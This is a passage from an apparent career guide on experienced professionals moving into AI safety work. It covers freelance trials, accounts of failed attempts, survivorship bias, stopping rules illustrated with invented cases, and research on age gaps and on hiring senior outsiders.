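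Emily Marais, the freelance web designer, went from volunteering to paid work more quickly. For six months she treated her commercial projects as a sideline while she redesigned AISafety.com's events page and rebuilt another organisation's site. After publishing her account on 9 June 2026, she found her first offer of paid work in the field in her email, as she reports in *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (Marais, 2026). AISafety.com has since relaunched its events page. By July she was interviewing freelancers and employers about a possible directory of freelancers for AI safety organisations. In her later comments on the forum, she does not say how the paid work went or whether the directory will go ahead.

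Marais thinks she would have had no offer by then if she had wanted a full-time job. At a conference in London, people who needed a designer suggested trying a small project together. An organisation loses little if it pays for two days of mediocre work, so it can take a chance on a stranger.

Marais also heard rumours of exploitation. People worried about AI want to help, they need to work for free before anyone will pay them, and some in the field expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. Marais thinks each of these is reasonable on its own, but that together they let organisations take advantage of people. A volunteer can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on one piece of work and an end date. If the organisation then wants more, the volunteer can name a price and find out whether it values the work enough to pay.

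Contracts suit some professions better than others. Josh Davidoff, an experienced grantmaking generalist who replied to Marais, thought they worked for jobs with a clear end and an agreed standard of quality, such as a website, a research memo or a one-off database clean-up. But somebody inside the organisation has to define the job first, which takes time that small organisations rarely have. A freelancer may notice that two managers want incompatible things but keep quiet for fear of overstepping. Handling such problems is a large part of a head of operations' job, so a successful contract is weaker evidence for an operations manager than for a designer.

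### Two attempts that failed

Richard Möhn stopped doing alignment research in March 2020 after four years. He had finished a computer science degree only in 2014, so he was younger than most of the people considered here, but *I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020) gives an unusually full list of the causes of his leaving.

Money was the most immediate problem. Möhn had lived on savings and part-time work until the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded him for nine months in 2019 and early 2020. He budgeted $5,000 a month, which had to cover his social insurance. When the funding ended, two funds rejected him. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to take part.

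His location made this worse. He lived in Kagoshima, in the far south of Japan, and for family reasons did not want to move. He rarely met other researchers, so few people could tell a funder that he was promising, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

He also knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. He had tried from the beginning to produce results and get hired, and spent up to a week on a single application. He later thought he should have spent the first two years or so on the basics, or at least stayed in one area instead of starting from scratch with each project. A mentor with time for a weekly call might have noticed this early. Someone who read his account suggested working as a machine-learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two and then applying, a route he had dismissed.

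Möhn went back to software, where he could tell whether his work was any good, and later worked as a developer at Spark Wave. He listed his strengths as making good software, writing well and working professionally. In 2020 these counted for less than mathematics, but METR and the AI Security Institute now advertise for people who have them. Reasons for stopping like these can disappear, so stopping need not be final. Another reader gave up on alignment in about 2005, became a software engineer, and returned in 2017 to do research as a hobby.

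Søren Elverlin's attempt failed mainly because the technology changed. He left a comfortable software job to found a start-up that would automate office work using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In return, client companies would supply data for alignment research. In November 2021 he put the chance of success at 20 per cent. In *Retrospective*, Elverlin (2023) says he invested about $55,000 of his own money and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund added $50,000. The application to the fund gave a 60 per cent chance of failure, so either his estimates changed or the application gave better odds than he believed.

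The company found one client, which paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project that produced none of the data Elverlin wanted. The client's automation department then started a competing project, and Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office. The release of GPT-4 also suggested that the odd failures of reasoning he had hoped to study were mostly signs that GPT-3 was not very capable. He closed the business in April 2023, after 18 months.

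He thought each of these obstacles was hard to predict, although it was foreseeable that some would arise. He could have tested for one of them much earlier. A reader asked why he had not done the client's work by hand at first, to see whether companies would sign up before he built anything. Elverlin replied that the client would probably have accepted a slower service for a few months, and that he might then have "failed faster, which is highly desirable". He had also kept the company quiet to avoid speeding up AI development, and this made it harder to find money and customers.

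Elverlin stayed in the field. The company was called AISafety.com, and he now leads the website that Marais worked on. The website has one full-time and one part-time employee, more than 30 volunteers and a budget of about $100,000 a year, according to its *About us* page.

### Why most published accounts end well

Failure is common among people with long careers too. Of the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026, seven felt they could not sustain the attempt. Five others had turned to building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three more were considering it. One interviewee worried that this would produce many disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed help to grow, but also thought that trying many things at once might be the best strategy when nobody knows what will work.

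Failure is more common than readers of career stories would guess. People like to write about their successes, and the organisations that helped them like to publish those accounts. People who fail are often tired and want to forget about it. Those still searching may need references, which gives them a reason to be discreet. One of the 2026 interviewees withheld criticism from organisations that might later have to provide one.

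Published accounts can make a move look much more likely to succeed than it is, if people who succeed are more likely to write one. Suppose 100 people try to move and 20 succeed. If half of those who succeed publish an account, and one in 20 of the others does, there will be ten accounts of success and four of failure. Someone who judged by those 14 accounts would put the chance of success at 71 per cent, when it was 20.

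Hindsight also changes the stories people tell. Moneer warned readers that his path now seemed more logical than it had felt at the time, that others might have done the same things and failed, and that he was probably giving himself too much credit and luck too little. The former aviation professional wrote her account before she knew how her move would turn out, partly because such accounts are so hard to find. It would help if course organisers asked every participant for an account on a fixed date, such as a year after the course, whatever had happened by then.

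### Setting a stopping rule

People who have already spent a lot on an attempt tend to give up too late. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, therefore recommends choosing "kill criteria", or conditions for quitting, in advance, while it is easier to be calm about them. Coaching for Leaders, a podcast that interviewed her, summarises her advice as setting both a state and a date. For example, someone might decide to stop if nobody has paid them for any AI safety work by 30 June, rather than if "it isn't going well". Wharton Executive Education (2023) also recommends a separate plan for obstacles that need not end a project.

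The founder of a small AI safety company burned out in early 2026 and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. The founder set no deadline for finding funding, and had to wait until Coefficient Giving turned down a budget of $1 million.

80,000 Hours' *Career planning series* suggests trying something for six to 24 months and then reviewing the plan. A spending limit should include lost pay and be an amount the household could lose completely, usually much less than its whole runway.

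Choosing the signals is more difficult. Praise is a poor signal. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* reports that the developer who took a policy degree got plenty of praise but no interviews. A single rejection is not much better, especially from a programme like MATS, whose admissions Transformer describes as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Better signals are a client who pays and comes back, a colleague who makes introductions without being asked, and progress to the later stages of hiring.

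Some arithmetic shows why the later stages matter so much. If each application has a chance p of reaching a given stage, the chance that n applications in a row all fall short of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Chapman's 51 applications led to a work test about one time in five, to interviews with about one employer in ten, and to one job. Someone with the same chances who sent 20 applications could expect this:

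| Stage | Chance per application | Chance that none of 20 gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Work test | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Interview | 10 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Job offer | 2 per cent | 67 per cent |

Twenty applications without an offer are almost no reason to stop, but if none of them led even to a work test, that is a strong sign that something is wrong. The problem may be a confusing CV or a bad choice of vacancies rather than the applicant, since either would spoil every application. It would be sensible to change those, send ten more, and stop if there is still no work test.

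Elverlin's experience suggests that someone whose plan depends on what AI can't yet do should also repeat the key experiment whenever a much better model comes out.

### A compliance manager's rule

Ruth, an invented example, is head of compliance at a British insurance company. She takes home £5,000 a month and has two teenagers. In January 2027 she decides that she can afford to lose £18,000 on trying to move into AI safety, and that she will end the attempt on 30 June 2028.

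| Deadline | Test | Cost | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Evening course and reading | Nothing | She can explain one organisation's plan and the best criticism of it, and wants to know more |
| July 2027 | Writes an incident-reporting procedure for a small nonprofit, unpaid | £500 in travel | The nonprofit uses it |
| December 2027 | A five-day paid contract during her holiday, a conference and ten applications | £1,000 | Someone pays her, and at least one employer sends her a work test |
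| March 2028 | Three months' unpaid leave and ten more applications | £15,000 | At least one interview |
| June 2028 | Back at work, finishing any hiring processes | Nothing | A job offer |

Her only exception is that if she is in a final round on 30 June, she will wait for that decision. She gives her sister a copy of the rule, because Duke also recommends finding someone "who loves you but doesn't care about your feelings".

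Suppose the nonprofit uses the procedure and pays Ruth £2,000 for a second one. Her 20 applications lead to four work tests and two interviews but no offer. She isn't in a final round on 30 June, so under her rule she stops.

Yet her results are as good as Chapman's were. If her chances stay the same, another 30 applications would give her a 45 per cent chance of at least one offer. The same rule would have stopped Chapman at the end of 2024, about five months before he got his job. Any rule strict enough to protect a family's savings will sometimes end a search that would have succeeded.

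Ruth could lose less by having separate rules for spending and searching. The spending rule would end the unpaid leave and the conferences for good. The search rule would let her apply for one or two especially suitable jobs a month while staying in her old job, with a new review date in a year. If she had received no work tests, she would have stopped in December 2027, before the leave, having spent only £1,500.

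### Alternatives to a full move

Ruth never resigned, so she loses nothing by returning to her profession. Returning is harder for people who resigned, though a year spent on AI may interest an employer that is struggling to use it.

Ruth could also advise part-time. Bec Cutter, a self-employed finance director in Australia, works for several organisations, including a paying client connected with effective altruism, and sits unpaid on the board of an AI safety organisation. She found these roles through people she had met, and prefers regular monthly work because it takes time to get to know an organisation. Cathy Bogaart, a Canadian with over 20 years in communications, expected to do more good by dividing her time among organisations that couldn't afford her full-time. She has been disappointed with the impact so far and is trying to choose clients more carefully. A nonprofit that needs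 a compliance expert for two days a month may never need one full-time, so part-time advice could be the better use of Ruth's skills even if a full-time job were available.

Ruth could also work on AI risk inside her current company. One senior professional who was trying to enter the field thought corporate AI governance would be easier to get into and probably better paid, but rejected it as less impactful. It probably is less impactful at most companies, whose AI policies mainly protect the company itself. An insurer that sells cover to AI developers could be an exception, because someone in Ruth's position might persuade it to require safety tests before providing cover, which no nonprofit can do.

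Finally, she could donate. A commenter on Chapman's account of his search argued that Chapman, at 57 and with decades of specialised knowledge, would do more good by staying in his career and giving money away than by looking for a job year after year, with worse odds as he aged. Another reader objected that Chapman had put off retirement only because he was worried about AI risks, and that experienced leaders were scarcer than beginners. Chapman conceded that donating might well do more good, and sooner. But he was somewhat burnt out and wanted to be personally involved, and wrote that he didn't "seem ready to be fully rational or selfless".

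The commenter's case depends on how much a person can give and on what the field lacks. If Ruth donated £1,000 a month, it would take her just over seven years to cover one year's pay for a research manager at the lowest salary in MATS's London advertisement. A partner in a large law firm could do it in a few months. Donations also do more good when organisations have suitable candidates but can't afford to hire them than when they have the money but can't find a manager. For someone with an ordinary professional salary and rare management experience, a search with a firm limit seems worth trying first, since they can still donate if it fails. They can also donate if it succeeds, as Chapman did when he got his job and gave $1,000 to each of eight nonprofits that had helped him.

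## Working in a young organisation after a senior career

A senior professional who takes a job at an AI safety nonprofit usually gives up some rank, whatever happens to their pay. Suppose Sofia, the 54-year-old chief operating officer of the hospital group, becomes head of operations at a nonprofit with 20 staff and reports to a 31-year-old director who used to be a researcher. She can do the work, but she has to get used to how her colleagues make decisions and how much they expect her to do herself.

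### What changes on arrival

At the hospital group, people knew from Sofia's title what she could approve and whom she could overrule. At the nonprofit, people listen most to colleagues with a good record of thinking about AI risk, and she doesn't have one yet. She has also lost her assistant and her finance team, so she checks receipts and fills in visa forms. She may feel that the nonprofit hired her for her judgment and is using her as a clerk. The director may think she is waiting for someone else to do routine work that everyone in the office shares.

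The director may be learning to manage at the same time. One participant in the 2026 study of organisations said researchers who had become managers out of duty were picking up the skills on the job, from outside courses and AI tools. Sofia will recognise many of a new manager's mistakes before he makes them. If she points out every one, he may think she wants his job, but if she says nothing, the nonprofit loses much of what it hired her for. He may also put off criticising her because correcting someone 23 years older feels presumptuous.

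Sofia will find few of the procedures she is used to. One participant in the same study listed what was missing: written processes, handovers when people leave, ways to store what staff know, and measures of progress. She comes from a sector where a missing procedure can kill a patient, so she may see negligence and start writing a manual. A nonprofit of 20 people shouldn't need three signatures to buy a laptop, so her colleagues may reasonably see the manual as bureaucracy.

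Another participant had run informal training for colleagues on how other sectors manage people, write standard procedures and monitor an organisation's health. The participant met a lot of friction but still thought the training could be very valuable. A newcomer might meet less resistance by starting with a failure everyone remembers, such as a late payroll, and writing only the procedure that would have prevented it.

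The study also described working habits that even someone who cares deeply about AI risk can find hard to adjust to. People explain their reasoning in great detail, question ordinary professional conventions and ask whether each activity is worth doing. Sofia might circulate a plan for a new office and find 40 comments on it the next morning, including one from a 24-year-old who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance the plan is a mistake. At the hospital group, a public comment like that from a junior colleague would have been an insult. Here it is probably meant to help, and colleagues may be more suspicious if she settles the matter privately with the director.

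They will also ask for reasons where she is used to citing standard practice. If she says that every charity of this size has a finance committee, someone will ask what the committee would prevent. Sofia may find it tiring to defend what her profession settled decades ago, but some of its habits suit organisations a hundred times larger. The nonprofit takes a risk too, because a clever colleague can easily argue away a rule that guards against a rare disaster nobody there has seen. Sofia will do better by giving an example, such as a fraud that a second signature would have stopped, than by appealing to her 30 years' experience.

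### Age and younger managers

Two readers of gergo's post on why experienced professionals fail to get jobs gave opposite accounts of how the field treats older people. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote that many young people are biased against their elders and assume they are closed-minded, incapable of learning and hard to work with. He said he had often met this bias in effective altruism. He thought newcomers also had to show that they shared left-leaning politics and atheism, which have no logical connection with AI safety.

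Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and was speaking for Successif, said he had not experienced prejudice about his age. He had to learn both the subject and how younger people in the community communicate, but he found this much like any other change of field. People were receptive to his ideas if he was open to theirs. He agreed that effective altruism leans left, but thought AI safety nonprofits lean left less than other nonprofits. It took him some time to realise that he could feel uncomfortable as the only person in the room with different views and still be welcome.

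Gruban's colleagues at Successif are probably more used than most to older newcomers, but even he warned that organisations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very similar to their founders or fail to integrate experienced professionals. The post gives Miller some support, as it says that hiring managers will expect an older person's mind to be harder to change and that this is probably true on average.

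Research on other workplaces also suggests that Miller's experience is not unusual. *Examining positive and negative perceptions of older workers* (2011) combined field and laboratory studies of how people judge workers of different ages. Age correlated at −0.30 with ratings for selection and −0.23 with ratings of interpersonal skills, but at +0.31 with ratings of reliability. A correlation of 0.30 means age accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings. An effect of this size is enough to keep some older applicants from getting a job, but small enough that many, like Gruban, may never notice it.

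Kunze and Menges (2017), in *Younger supervisors, older subordinates*, studied what happens when older people work for younger managers. They surveyed 7,802 employees at 61 German companies, and 175 top managers rated their own company's performance against its competitors (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Mind the (‘age-inverse’) gap in the workplace*, 2016). On average, a quarter of the working relationships involved a younger manager (Fradera, *Young bosses supervising older workers fosters resentment, harms performance*, 2016). Where the age gaps in those relationships were larger, employees across the company felt anger, fear and disgust more often, and companies with more of these emotions performed worse. The Columbian, an American newspaper, reports 12 per cent more negative emotions at companies with more younger managers of older staff.

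Kunze and Menges attribute the resentment to people's expectations of when they should reach each stage of a career. An employee of 50 whose new boss is 35 has been overtaken by someone they expected to be behind them. Nobody overtook Sofia, and she chose a field where nearly everyone is younger, so the effect is probably weaker for career-changers. The study is also a survey of only 61 companies, so it cannot show that the age gaps caused the poor performance.

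The link with performance appeared only where staff expressed their feelings towards their supervisors. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because staff may do so more in organisations that prize candour. Asking people to hide their feelings would be a poor remedy, because, as Fradera points out, hiding them for long can lead to depression and worse thinking. Kunze and Menges recommend that companies put less emphasis on hierarchy and career timetables, which many AI safety organisations already do.

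A manager's ability may matter more than the age gap. Research described by Columbia Business School found that employees who thought their boss was competent considered the promotion system fair, even if the boss lacked the usual signs of status. Those signs mattered more when the boss seemed less competent. Sofia is therefore more likely to resent a reluctant 31-year-old manager than a good one, and training the director might help more than finding her an older boss.

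Time may not solve the problem. Scholarios and Van der Heijden (2021) found that an age difference between supervisor and employee affected some of the supervisor's ratings more when the two had worked together for longer. The evidence is more encouraging for older newcomers who will manage younger staff. Wang (2024), who combined 217 studies of first-line and middle managers, found that older managers did slightly worse at their own tasks but that their staff did slightly better. According to *Research Magazine 2023*, the results were much the same whatever the age gap between manager and staff.

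### Whether senior people perform as well after a move

Employers who hire someone for an outstanding record assume that the person can repeat it elsewhere. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) tested this assumption on 1,052 stock analysts whom a trade magazine had ranked among the best in their industry between 1988 and 1996. Analysts who changed banks usually kept the same city, clients and subject, so a change in their ranking probably reflected the change of employer.

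In the year after a move, 46 per cent of the star analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later. About 36 per cent of those who moved left the new bank within three years. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour. New colleagues sometimes resented the stars' pay and kept information from them. The stars also tended not to change their methods until their results slipped, and by then they had a bad reputation.

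How far analysts' performance fell after a move depended on where they went, so the fall can't be explained only by the small slip that often follows a top ranking. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper on star analysts, found the largest decline among those who moved to less capable firms and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years. Those who joined better firms, or brought colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

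Most senior people who enter AI safety move alone from a large organisation to a small one, which was the worst combination for the analysts. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* found that the type of job mattered too. Analysts hired to strengthen an existing activity recovered, while those hired to start a new one did worse in the long term as well as the short term. Sofia's nonprofit wants her to build an operations function from almost nothing, so it should expect a harder start than an organisation hiring someone to run an existing one.

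Work that depends on a team is also harder to transfer. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, firms can easily hire retail brokers from outside, but people who sell to large institutions rely more on colleagues. By the same reasoning, an accountant who prepares a charity's returns alone should settle in faster than a head of operations.

Evidence about chief executives is less consistent. Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a business blog, summarises research on 20 General Electric managers who moved to other companies. Nine joined companies whose situation matched their experience. For example, a cost-cutter joined a mature business. Shares in those companies did 14.1 per cent a year better than expected, while shares in the other 11 did 39.8 per cent worse. But Hamori and colleagues (2015) found that chief executives who had already run a company of similar size or in a related industry did worse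 than first-time chief executives.

The two findings may be compatible. Having faced the same kind of problem could help, while a company that looks very familiar may tempt a new leader to repeat old solutions. Twenty managers are too few to settle the matter, but employers should still ask whether a candidate has built something small and chaotic, not only whether they have held the same title.

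All these studies come from business, and most cover people who stayed in the same profession, so they leave out the time it takes to learn about AI safety. But a star analyst has to match an exceptional record to count as a success, while Sofia only has to do better than whoever would otherwise run the nonprofit's operations. If that person is a researcher with no operations training, Sofia could perform well below her old standard and still be a great improvement.

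### A hire who succeeded and one who failed

The best example of a successful outsider is still the senior professional, described in the 2026 study of organisations, who dealt with outside institutions. Much of this person's value came from knowing how people outside the field work, and that knowledge didn't depend on the previous employer's systems. The new colleagues lacked it, so they had less reason to question it. The account comes from inside the field and gives no name or figures, so nobody can check how large the benefit was.

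No AI safety organisation appears to have published a comparable account of a senior outsider who failed. Employers have good reasons not to, since the field is so small that many readers would recognise the person. The hiring managers who became wary of outsiders after bad experiences have not said publicly what went wrong.

Groysberg and colleagues describe how Arthur Kirsch, the head of the equity business at the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert, took 70 colleagues to County NatWest Securities when Drexel collapsed in 1990. County NatWest's British parent wanted to expand in the United States. Kirsch had the right experience and brought a team, but they could not rebuild the business they had had at Drexel, so most of the stars left in less than two years. Kirsch resigned in December 1992. A former hospital executive who needs an experienced finance department to be effective could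 have the same problem at a nonprofit that has none.

### Promoting insiders or hiring outsiders

An organisation can avoid some of these risks by promoting its own staff. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell, 2011) compared external hires with insiders promoted into similar jobs at the US investment-banking arm of a financial company between 2003 and 2009. The external hires had more experience and education, and their pay started around 18 per cent higher, but they got lower performance ratings for the first two years. Those who stayed had caught up by the third year. External hires were also dismissed at a 61 per cent higher rate and resigned at a 21 per cent higher rate.

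The gap was slightly larger among traders and salespeople, whose results are easy to measure, so prejudice among supervisors doesn't seem to explain it. Bidwell also found that outsiders got lower ratings and higher pay at another investment bank and a publisher. Outsiders recommended by an employee ranked somewhat higher than other outsiders and accepted lower total pay, which gives some support to AI safety's habit of hiring through contacts.

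Insiders have further advantages in AI safety. They know the disagreements about strategy, their colleagues have seen how they behave under pressure, and they have already shown that they care about the mission. A small nonprofit may also be unable to afford an outside hire's higher salary or survive two years of weak performance from its head of operations.

However, Bidwell found that insiders had much less of an advantage when the promotion took them into a different kind of work. About 5 per cent of internal moves combined a promotion with a transfer to another unit or type of job, and the people who made them did little better at first than outsiders. A researcher who becomes head of operations is making this kind of move. Bidwell also left out the cost of preparing people for promotion, which is high in a field where few managers can teach the job.

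Success in a job is also a poor guide to success in managing it. Benson, Li and Shue studied sales workers at 131 firms for *Promotions and the Peter Principle* and found that firms gave too much weight to current performance when other information would have better predicted who would manage well. Outstanding salespeople were more likely to be promoted, but their new subordinates then tended to sell less, according to NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018). A firm might accept this because the hope of promotion makes everyone sell harder. This reason is weaker in AI safety, where some researchers become managers only because they feel they ought to.

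Promoting a senior researcher also removes a supervisor from a field that already has too few. Hiring an outsider like Sofia would leave the researcher free to guide juniors. The case for insiders is therefore strongest for jobs close to what they already do, such as leading a research team. For finance or operations, an outsider who can consult a well-informed colleague looks like the better choice, if the organisation can wait for them to settle in.

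LeahC, another reader of gergo's post, connects policy organisations with lobbyists who have worked for 20 to 40 years or more, and recommends hiring such people for short projects. LeahC thinks effective altruism organisations are weird, though not necessarily in a bad way, and that well-established people may be uncomfortable joining one permanently. After a project, the two sides can continue working together or part without hard feelings.

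### What to agree before the first day

Much of the friction Sofia faces comes from assumptions that neither side has mentioned. She and the director could discuss them in an afternoon, before she resigns from the hospital group, and write down the result:

| Subject | What Sofia and the director might agree |
|---|---|
| Authority | Sofia can spend up to £10,000 on any one item, hire operations staff, and introduce or abolish internal procedures. The director decides everything else. |
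| Reporting line | She reports only to the director, and they meet every week. Either can ask advice from a named board member who has managed a larger organisation. |
| First 90 days | In the first month she talks to all 20 staff and changes only what is illegal or dangerous. By day 60 she fixes two problems they have chosen. On day 90 she presents a plan for the year. |
| Strategic disagreement | She puts her objection in writing. The director replies in writing within two weeks and makes the decision. She can ask the board to review it once. |
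| Grounds for parting | Either side can end the arrangement at six months. Before then, the director has to name the problem in writing and allow six weeks to correct it, except in cases of serious misconduct. |

Authority needs the most detail, because a job title means little in a young organisation. It helps to go through real decisions from the past year, such as those about a lease, a pay rise and a dispute between two researchers, and ask who would make each one now. If the director would still make all three, Sofia is being offered an administrator's job and should know that before she accepts. The rest of the staff also need to see the answers, or they will keep taking every question to the director.

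The first 90 days can show whether Sofia is learning, but not how good she will be. At the bank Bidwell studied, outsiders took until their third year to catch up. The director could ask whether she understands why the nonprofit works as it does, and whether colleagues have started to bring her their problems. Sofia should ask for blunt feedback after 30 days, since the star analysts changed their habits only after their reputations had suffered. She could also give the director feedback at that meeting, which would make it easier for him to criticise someone so much older.

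The director also has to say whether he wants her opinion on strategy. Suppose a frontier lab offers the nonprofit a large contract, and Sofia thinks accepting it would compromise the nonprofit's independence. Some directors would want her to make the full argument, and others would want her only to check the terms. She could work happily either way if she knew which he wanted. They should also agree on whether she can refuse work she considers harmful and whether she can disagree with the nonprofit in public.

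Discussing how to part before starting a job is awkward, but it could make employers more willing to hire outsiders. Someone who had worked in regulated financial and professional services wrote, in response to the 2026 interviews, that firms in those industries largely accept that some hires will be bad. They limit the damage with consistent hiring and active performance management, and regard an empty post as the bigger risk. Bidwell's figures suggest this can work, because outsiders' average performance was low mainly due to an unusually large share who performed poorly. An employer that quickly recognises a bad match can therefore avoid much of the loss.

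The grounds should describe conduct or results, such as missing two payroll deadlines or repeatedly overruling the researchers on research. "Poor cultural fit" is too vague, because it could mean anything from bullying colleagues to not knowing the field's jargon. An early exit would also hurt Sofia much more than the nonprofit, since the hospital group will have filled her old post. She could reasonably ask for three months' pay if the director ends the arrangement at the six-month review without a serious fault on her part.
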